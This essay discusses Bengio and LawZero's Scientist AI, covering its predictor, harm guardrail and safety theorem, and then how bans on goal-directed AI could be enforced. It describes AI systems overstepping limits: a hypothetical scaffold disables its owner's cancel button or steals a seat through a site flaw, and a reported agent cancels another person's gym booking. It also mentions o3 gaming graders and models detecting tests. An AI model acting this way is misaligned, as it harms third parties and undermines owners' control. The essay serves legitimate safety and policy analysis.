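In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an oracle with no interest in its own success. This Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. They expected people to use it to speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems and help design superintelligence more safely. They open their discussion of agency with Herbert's commandment, although they want a machine that is highly intelligent and lacks only desires.

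The 2026 version starts by relabelling the training data so that the system can learn about writers' purposes without adopting them. A program would turn each piece of text into a record of who claimed what, where and when. It would record a statement as fact only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone had run, or a proven result. If a thousand websites say that the Earth is flat, the system would learn that they made this claim, but perhaps nothing about the Earth.

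Developers would then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate whether statements are true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves after someone has taken all the evidence into account. Suppose half the hotels in a city have quiet rooms. Of the quiet hotels, 90% advertise quiet rooms, but so do 80% of the noisy ones. A language model that has read all their websites learns that hotels claim to be quiet 85% of the time, and it will tend to continue a hotel's website in the same way. The probability that a hotel is quiet, given that it makes the claim, is much lower:

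(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The claim raises the probability that the hotel is quiet only from 50% to 53%, because noisy hotels make it almost as often as quiet ones. Suppose a guest then complains about noise, which happens in 5% of reviews of quiet hotels and 40% of reviews of noisy ones. The same calculation, starting from 53%, gives 12%. The Predictor should answer "12%" whether or not the person asking has already booked.

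The real target is a posterior over whole theories of how the world works, with shorter theories starting out more probable. No computer can calculate it exactly, so Bengio and colleagues require a training score, called the loss, that reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the posterior. They expect the Predictor to get closer to that minimum as developers use more computing power.

Hardly any data about politics or psychology would count as plain fact, so the Predictor learns to answer factual questions about them with the help of a component called the Explainer. For every recorded claim, the Explainer must offer "the claim is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as "the hotel wants bookings". The Predictor must then assign each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to better account for the records.

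Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent unjustified confidence. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than a 95% chance when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training if the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask it. They assume this condition holds, and nobody has tested it on a trained system.

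### No reward for consequences

Accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from influencing events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who must predict Brazil's World Cup result while playing for Brazil. He can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

Because of this incentive, Bengio and colleagues want training to depend only on past data, a condition they call "consequence-invariance". Under this condition, developers must not even choose between two saved versions of the Predictor by checking which one's forecasts came true in use. They can add what happened to the data for a later training run, where it is treated like any other evidence. The footballer gains nothing by losing on purpose if only past matches affect his score.

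The Predictor could still answer questions about the effects of its own answers. If many voters trust it, a forecast that a candidate will win may help that candidate win. The design handles this by having the Predictor estimate what would happen if the system released a particular forecast. Suppose a 90% forecast for one candidate would make the true chance 90%, while a 10% forecast would make it 10%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the surrounding code has to choose between them by a rule that people can read. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that is least definite about the future, but here the two are equally definite. Whoever writes the tie-breaking rule would be helping to choose the winner, so it might be sensible to publish no forecast.

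Under the formal definition of consequence-invariance, training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that were equally likely beforehand. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, partly under the influence of the published forecast. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard toward −5. It can still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes many possible goals but not all, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

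### When the system withholds an answer

Someone could ask a disinterested Predictor how to make a poison and get an honest answer. The design therefore includes a guardrail. Designers list the harms that count, and the guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how likely those harms are if the system releases its answer and if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

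In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this estimate. Suppose the chance of harm would be 1% if the system didn't answer. Answering would then raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. If the threshold were, say, 0.1, the system would instead return a symbol meaning "no prediction". It would answer a question about rain in Montreal, because the answer wouldn't change the risk of harm.

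Log-odds measure relative changes, so doubling a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69, about as much as raising it from 30% to 46%. Bengio and colleagues put a floor under very small probabilities, which designers could set high enough that trivial risks no longer block useful answers. But with a high floor, the measure would also miss a small increase in the risk of something disastrous.

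Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, all of them would fall below a threshold of 0.1 and be allowed. If the effects added, the total would be 5, raising a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and assume separately that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within an overall limit. They also assume that not answering is the safer choice. That is reasonable for a question about the toxin, but not when someone asks whether their chest pain is a heart attack.

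LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety need not conflict. That may be true of the Predictor's honesty, but the whole system does give up usefulness for safety. The guardrail withheld the answer about the toxin because the answer was accurate.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a Predictor that develops a hidden aim despite all these precautions. To cause serious harm, it would have to mislead its own guardrail many times in a coordinated way. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a listed harm by more than the overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

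chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues imagine dividing all the randomly initialised networks that training could start from into groups with about the same loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

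The proof is short. Within each group, the dangerous share after training is at most C times what it was at the start, so it can't exceed C × R, and neither can the average over all the groups. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for this but no measurements.

They argue that R is small because large-scale harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

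The illustration is too generous, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A Predictor that fails to recognise despair in teenage slang could misjudge thousands of messages because of that one flaw, with no plan to harm anyone. All those errors together would then be about as likely as the single flaw. An appendix to the paper acknowledges a version of this problem, that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

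C should be small because no training signal points toward dangerous predictors. This is the more persuasive half of the argument, and it rests on consequence-invariance. Reinforcement learning gave o3 a habit of pleasing graders because that habit scored well. If a Predictor's score depends only on past data, arranging future events cannot improve it. Training could still favour a dangerous predictor by accident, if danger were correlated with some other feature that improved the score.

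Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with a similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal very little about the networks that do, which matter most.

### Problems outside the theorem

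The theorem covers only hidden aims, not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by what the ideal posterior would predict, not by what actually happens. If a new chemical is explosive but the training data contain no sign of it, a Predictor that predicts that it is safe is wrong but not "dangerous" in their sense. The argument also covers only a single Predictor, and they leave the interaction of several to future work.

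They list requirements for separating claims from facts but give no finished method. Some cases would be hard. For example, a drug company's published trial results look like measurements, but the company may have left out patients who did badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors shouldn't matter much, because the verified facts mainly teach the system what a factual statement looks like. But errors that all favour one side, as a company's omissions would, are more serious than random ones.

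The strongest objection in the paper is that the Predictor might learn the wrong meaning of "true". Developers can check its mathematical answers against proofs, but on political questions it might learn to report what a well-informed person would say instead of what is true, and developers would have trouble noticing the difference. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out, and not just what people would say, "eliciting latent knowledge".

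Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact about the world often explains many claims, measurements and contradictions at once, so training should favour the ordinary meaning of "true" over a hidden substitute. This argument works well against bizarre substitutes, but "what experts would say" is harder to exclude because it is also simple and nearly always agrees with the truth. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem, since a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio maintained that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The paper doesn't establish that much, because its accuracy result depends on the Predictor learning the intended meaning of the question.

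*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong responding to the 2025 design, raises a different worry, that someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The 2026 Predictor returns probabilities, not plans, so it would not produce such a list on its own. But a scientist needs possible cures to evaluate, and some other component has to suggest them. The guardrail would then have to recognise that such a plan was dangerous, which would be easy if the plan openly called for a superintelligent agent and harder if it called for "automated laboratory software".

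The same post argues that nobody can learn what causes what just by observing. People who carry umbrellas get wet more often than people who don't, but umbrellas don't cause rain. People usually find out what causes something by changing one thing and seeing what follows, which a passive system can't do. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. A stronger reply is that the training data can include millions of experiments run by other people. A Predictor could learn from a published drug trial that the drug works, without running the trial itself.

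That reply doesn't help with questions that nobody has tested. If two theories fit all existing data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues would have the system give weight to both and not seek an experiment to decide between them. A person who wants to decide can still use the Predictor to choose an experiment. Suppose one theory gives an experiment a 90% chance of a positive result and the other gives it 10%. Running it would yield about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. If the theories predict 60% and 50%, it would yield only about 0.007 bits. A short program can rank experiments by this figure, and researchers can run the best one. The Predictor doesn't need a goal for this, although the researchers are slower than an autonomous laboratory.

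### What exists so far

LawZero appears not to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. The papers on its research page set out the design or study existing models. One tests whether Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect when someone interferes with their internal activity. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work on Scientist AI as under way.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned two demonstrations. In the first, it would train small models from scratch, with fewer than ten billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a large existing model with the new method and check whether deception falls without a loss of ability. The second approach is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, because the existing model may already have picked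 up goals. The team had also found that many open-weight models scored worse on standard tests after almost any further training, probably because their makers had tuned them to those tests. This makes it harder to measure how much the new method itself reduces ability.

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists at the time, far too little to train a leading model. Its immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. This could be useful soon, but the agents it monitored would still have whatever goals their training gave them.

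Bengio expects a full Scientist AI to match or exceed ordinary models, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal relationships that still hold when circumstances change. He also expects training to cost about the same. These predictions are plausible, but reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and nobody has shown that the Scientist AI method can equal it.

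### How a predictor becomes an agent

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. Suppose a traveller has to reach Lisbon by Friday. A scaffold lists some possible actions and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the traveller would be to arrive on time if the system took each one. The scaffold carries out the action most likely to succeed, observes the result and repeats the process. If a strike closes the airport, the probabilities change and the scaffold switches to a train. The combined system is goal-directed, although the Predictor is unchanged and would work the same way if the traveller wanted to stay at home.

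The table gives invented probabilities for four actions, and two versions of a guardrail. One version lists only physical injury as a harm, while the other also lists damage to other people's interests and the owner's loss of control.

| Possible action | Chance of arriving by Friday | Passes if only injury counts | Passes the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket with a connection | 85% | Yes | Yes |
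| Buy a direct ticket | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| Buy a direct ticket and disable the owner's cancel button | 94% | Yes | No |
| Use a flaw in the airline's site to take another passenger's seat | 97% | Yes | No |

With the shorter list, the scaffold steals a seat. If the airline's site didn't have the flaw that allows this, the scaffold would disable the cancel button, because a trip that nobody can cancel is more likely to happen. Preventing cancellation is an instrumental goal of the sort Bostrom described, but the Predictor has no desire to stay in control. It correctly reports which actions work, and the loop always picks the most effective one. Removing motivation from a model therefore doesn't remove the danger from a system that includes the model.

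Something similar has already happened with an ordinary agent. Lu and Bengio recount an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the first person on the waiting list. The user had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but it couldn't. The user's goal was clear and harmless, so reading it beforehand would not have revealed the problem. A guardrail could have prevented the cancellation if its designers had thought to list harm to other customers.

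A thorough list may still not be enough, because a scaffold that searches widely will find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the scaffold compares 100,000 plans, 10,000 of them harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, leaving ten. If harmful shortcuts work better than anything else, the scaffold will choose one of those ten. More searching makes this more likely.

Bengio's answer is to train one network both to propose actions and to predict harm. The system would also estimate how reliable its predictions are, and training would keep it from favouring actions whose risk it can't judge well. Bengio thinks the mathematics behind the Predictor can be extended to such an agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't do this, and LawZero describes agents as current research. For now, Lu and Bengio recommend using the Predictor alongside limits on permissions, independent checks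 and outside monitoring. Before a scaffold installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate whether the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and other controls would check whether the scaffold has permission to install it.

### Goals that people can read

Putting the goal in the scaffold still has advantages. An inspector can read which outcome the loop pursues, but finding a goal hidden in a model's weights, like o3's, takes an elaborate experiment. An owner who wants a different outcome can edit a line of code instead of retraining the model and hoping the old goal is gone. If the goal was reckless, a court can ask who wrote it.

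These advantages shrink as the scaffold becomes more complicated. A line such as "maximise the chance of a satisfied customer" is readable, but its effect depends on how the Predictor interprets "satisfied", and the sub-goals appear only as the system runs. Some of the scaffold may not be readable, because Bengio and colleagues allow it to query an ordinary, untrusted agent and use the Predictor only to check what that agent proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the part that generates ideas to be neutral, and rely on the estimator to reject misleading arguments. In both cases, a hidden goal could influence which options the system considers, even if it couldn't get a harmful one approved.

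Scientist AI fits the ban on training that rewards effects on the world almost exactly, since the strictest version of that ban comes from Bengio and colleagues. If the design works as well as Bengio hopes, people would give up much less under the ban than it appears, because they would get capable answers and capable agents without reinforcement learning. The agents would still have goals, but the ban would prevent a model from having goals that its makers don't know about.

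The design would be less useful under a ban on any goal-directed behaviour. That ban would allow the bare Predictor but not a loop that books travel, so the loss of agents would be as great as before. It might also outlaw the guardrail, which tries to avoid harm by choosing whether to release an answer. Bengio called the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing". The ban on standing goals has the same problem, since the guardrail tries to prevent harm for as long as the system runs, without any user asking it to. Lawmakers would have to exempt the guardrail and then decide which other protective goals deserve an exemption.

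The design could help most with a rule that requires human approval. In the 200-step coding job, the cheapest safe arrangement depended on someone identifying the five irreversible steps. A scaffold could use the Predictor to check each step and send only those five to an engineer. The other 195 would run without human approval, so the law would have to accept a machine's judgment about which steps need it.

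## Could a ban be enforced, and would narrower rules do better?

To enforce a ban on machine motivation, regulators must be able to find breaches and stop them. They could step in when a company trains a model, when it releases the model, when someone builds a product around it, or when people use the product. Evidence of a breach becomes easier to interpret at each later stage, but the number of parties to watch grows from a few companies to more than a billion users.

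### Training runs

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. With help from chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers, a government could probably find out who is training a large model. It would learn much less about what the training rewards. From outside, a data centre looks the same whether it is rewarding a model for finding cheap bookings or teaching one to predict the weather.

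To enforce a rule against rewarding a model in training for its effects on the world, inspectors would need the developer's records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on. The developer would hand over a log of its code, data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors would check that every snapshot matched the log. They could also repeat a short stretch of training to see whether one logged version led to the next.

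Checking random snapshots against a company's log works much better for long runs than for short ones. If a company omits an illegal run that used 1% of its chip time, an inspector who checks 300 snapshots has a 95% chance of catching it. If the run used 0.01%, the chance is only 3%. Short runs matter because they can change a model's character. Samyani and Jozdien needed just 100 steps to make a small model more truthful, and someone with worse intentions could presumably make one less truthful in as few steps, on unregistered chips.

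### Release, and the withdrawal of June 2026

Inspectors can examine a finished model before its release if the developer gives them its weights and training data. They may still miss a goal if the model detects that it is being tested. A developer can avoid a rule that applies only at release by keeping the model for its own staff, who may use it for months before any customer does. After this year's failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

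A state can act very quickly when a model is released if it knows which firm is responsible. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic took the models off the market altogether. Officials only had to name the models to a company with a known address and a business to protect, without establishing either model's motivation.

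The legal basis was weak, however. The Commerce Department treated access by foreigners as a kind of export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department's export bureau had said potential access to such things is not a release. The government also had no export category for model weights, because it had rescinded the rule that would have created one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and suggests that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

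The administration then had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6. This convinced Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that the policy extended beyond Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but kept it secret. Conner points out that it is unclear which models the framework covers. A ban on motivation run this way would be fast, but developers couldn't tell beforehand whether a design was legal.

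### Models that anyone can download

The June withdrawal worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people worldwide could have made copies by 12 June, and an order to Anthropic would not have affected those copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls can help before publication, but that the developer loses control afterwards.

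Even if a developer complies with every rule, anyone who downloads its model can turn it into an illegal agent by adding a scaffold, training it a little more or removing a guardrail.

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind and had just matched the score of Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that score, less than five months after Washington forced Fable 5 off the market.

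Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can finish. General scores may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those whose questions developers couldn't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking, which is closer to what worried the government in June. Companies with closed models may also have stronger ones that they haven't released.

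Even by the longest of these estimates, a ban that applied only to companies hosting their own models would delay the spread of an ability by less than a year. Officials could use that time to prepare, for example by having banks and hospitals repair weaknesses that a hosted model had found. To delay the spread longer, they would have to stop developers from publishing weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban over the summer and declined it. American courts might also block one, though their rulings would not bind Moonshot either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate, while Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

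### Scaffolds, products and users

An inspector who reads a scaffold can often see what the system is for, how long it runs and what it may spend. That makes products a good place to enforce a ban on standing goals, but the maker of a product may not have built the system that breaks the law. One company might sell a ticket-buying agent that stops after each purchase, and another might sell a scheduler that runs any program once an hour. If a traveller connects the two and types, "See if there's a cheaper seat," the traveller has the rebooker, with its standing goal, though neither company made one. Banning schedulers would be absurd, since office computers have used them for decades.

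Regulators would need help from businesses that agents depend on, such as cloud hosts, app stores and payment companies. A card network could require automated buyers to identify themselves and refuse payment from any without a registered owner. This would catch honest and careless companies, but it would miss an agent that logs in with its owner's password and pays with its owner's ordinary card.

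The last stage is use, when inspectors can see what systems do but rarely why. An airline may notice that a customer has cancelled eleven tickets in a month but not know whether a person or a program did it. The company hosting the model has better records, but checking them all would mean reading millions of private conversations. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer needn't keep any records. A rule requiring human approval is easier to enforce at this stage than a rule about goals. A business can log who approved what, but the log can't show whether anyone read the proposal first. A ban on felt desires would give inspectors nothing to look for at any of these stages.

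### The competition problem

Even if inspectors could find every breach at home, a government might not want to enforce the ban while a rival ignored it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory.

The problem has the form of a two-player game in which countries A and B each choose whether to build goal-directed AI or obey a ban on it, and neither can see what the other is doing. In each cell of the table, the first number shows how well A does and the second how well B does. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

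| | B obeys | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B obeys the ban, A gets 4 by building and 3 by obeying. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and nothing by obeying. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

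The game changes if each side believes that goal-directed AI also endangers the country that builds it, perhaps because a system that escapes control would harm its own makers first. That belief subtracts some amount, d, from the payoff of whoever builds. With d = 1.5, the table becomes:

| | B obeys | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A builds** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Now A does best by obeying if B obeys, and by building if B builds. What A should do depends on q, the probability that B will obey. Obeying is better for A when

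3q > q(4 − d) + (1 − q)(2 − d),

which simplifies to q > 2 − d. With d = 1.5, A should obey if it is more than 50% confident in B. With a milder danger of d = 1.2, it needs more than 80% confidence. If d is below 1, no amount of trust is enough, and if d is above 2, A should obey even if it expects B to cheat.

Inspections can help by raising q, and evidence of danger can help by raising d. Together they could make a treaty possible even if neither would be enough alone. But the two governments may disagree about d, and neither can prove the other wrong before an accident. If either thinks the danger is small, both are back in a situation like the one in the first table.

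Danger that crosses borders also weakens the argument for holding back, because a country gains less safety by abstaining the more certain it is that another will build. If country A's AI and country B's AI each had an independent 20% chance of ruining both countries, A's decision to build would raise the total risk from zero to 20% if B obeyed the ban, but only from 20% to 36% if B was already building.

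Companies play a similar game, and a government can change their payoffs with fines, but the companies have more trouble changing the game themselves. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

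Speeches in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail. It still gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing slowing down with their rivals. A law that bound every company would avoid this problem, because companies wouldn't need to make agreements with each other.

### What happened to three other bans

Governments have tried to ban other technologies that appealed to some people, including reproductive cloning, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. These attempts are useful comparisons because they relied on very different definitions.

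After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries soon outlawed the cloning of babies. Britain's embryo law of 1990 defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that it therefore didn't cover cloned embryos, which scientists make without fertilisation. Parliament took under three weeks to pass the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. A court could apply this rule without asking what the doctor wanted or what the embryo would become.

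The bans on human cloning have held well, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. International law contributed little. Countries couldn't agree on a treaty because some also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research, so the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The bans held mainly because hardly anyone wanted to break them. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, which made the procedure plainly unsafe for people, and a country gained no advantage over its neighbours by allowing it. Widespread revulsion also helped, as Hoel hopes it would against AI. Goal-directed systems differ from cloning in almost every respect that mattered, since they are profitable, millions of people already use them, and inspectors have no single medical procedure to look for.

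The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, depends much more on purpose. It forbids germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. This rule allows medical research to continue, but somebody has to find out what the flask is for, and the treaty created no inspection body.

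The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could object to inspections of their training records on the same grounds.

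Still, no government now openly defends having biological weapons. One reason is that germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them, so many generals never thought them worth having. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. In terms of the game, d was high for most countries. The ban failed where one government judged the weapons useful and nobody could check compliance.

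Autonomous weapons are the closest comparison, because the debate over them is also about how much a machine decides for itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that armed forces have for decades used the Phalanx gun, the Patriot missile system and Harpy-type munitions, all of which can attack targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger each time. A broad ban would therefore require states to agree to give up weapons they already have.

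These states haven't agreed on a definition of what they would be banning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A UN body, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, has been working on an international definition. Its draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks.

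Delegates have argued over nearly every word of the definition. They dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December. In a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate calls "functionally integrated", a phrase from the December draft, ambiguous and potentially very broad, and welcomes a replacement. In another transcript, Nigeria's delegate calls the definition clear and technologically neutral. The choice between "and" and "or" also matters. One U.S. Congress bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own, while another covers those that can "select and engage" them. A missile battery that identifies aircraft and then waits for an officer to choose one and fire could be autonomous under the first bill but not the second.

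The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that no list of verbs will settle this, because people and machines share the work of choosing a target. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that enemy radars are fair targets, store the radars' signals in its memory and set how close a match must be. The weapon then circles an area, finds a matching signal and dives on that radar, so it chooses the particular target from the kind people chose. With the ticket-buyer, the traveller likewise specifies Lisbon by Friday and the machine picks the flight. Under the UN draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of the target. A ban on standing goals that followed this approach would have to cover the ticket-buyer.

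Countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva last month, on 21 November, without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will instead draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons in October. Campaigners counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major powers including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine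 accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

More than ten years of talks have produced no treaty, and disagreement over definitions is only part of the reason. Powerful countries also expect to benefit from these weapons, which they don't expect from cloning. Yet the experts have made progress on practical limits. Their draft includes limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area, against which kinds of target and how many times. It also says the weapon must not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, and that people must be able to deactivate it in time. Delegates could write these limits without deciding what counts as a machine's own choice.

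### Narrower rules

Similar limits could apply to civilian agents. A law might require every agent that spends money to have a budget, an expiry date and a list of places where it may act. The rebooking agent could then be allowed to spend up to £200 on three airlines' sites until Friday. A bank or other outside system would enforce the budget by refusing any payment that exceeded it, so the limit wouldn't depend on the model's motives or honesty. An inspector could test the limit by trying to overspend.

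Permissions only help if they are specific. The agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class had its owner's permission to use the booking system. Permission to change only the owner's bookings would have prevented this if the gym's software enforced that limit, but permission to "manage bookings" would not. The more general the agent's work, the more such details someone has to foresee.

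**Human approval for high-stakes acts** would fill some of those gaps and be much less burdensome than approval for everything. Lawmakers could require it for payments above a certain amount, medical treatment, deleting records and anything else that people can't undo. The weapons debate has shown that delay is a problem. Sari thinks that returning control to a person before each attack would slow a weapon so much that it defeated the purpose. Sari also considers having the weapon break off whenever a situation goes beyond what it can lawfully handle alone. An AI travel agent could follow the same rule while its owner slept. It could reserve a seat if the airline allowed free cancellation, and otherwise wait until its owner woke up, though sometimes the seat would be gone by then.

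Under liability rules, companies choose their own safeguards and pay for failures. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to injury, damaged property and lost data, so a traveller given a poor itinerary would have to rely on other laws.

Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent enormous ones. Suppose a company worth £10 billion has agents with a 1% chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage. The average damage is £10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own average loss is only £100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend £200 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, although everyone else would gain greatly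 from it. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if any insurer could cover such a sum, but after a true loss of control there might be no working court in which to sue.

Licensing would act before harm occurs, by requiring developers to satisfy an authority that their safeguards work before they train or release a powerful model. According to Just Security, US courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in a new statute or existing legal authority. The president's June order expressly disclaims licensing, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order has the government build a benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a licensing system would require. A published standard of this kind would have spared Anthropic some of the confusion it faced in June. However, a licence is only as reliable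 as the tests behind it, and licensing does nothing about model weights that a foreign company has already put online.

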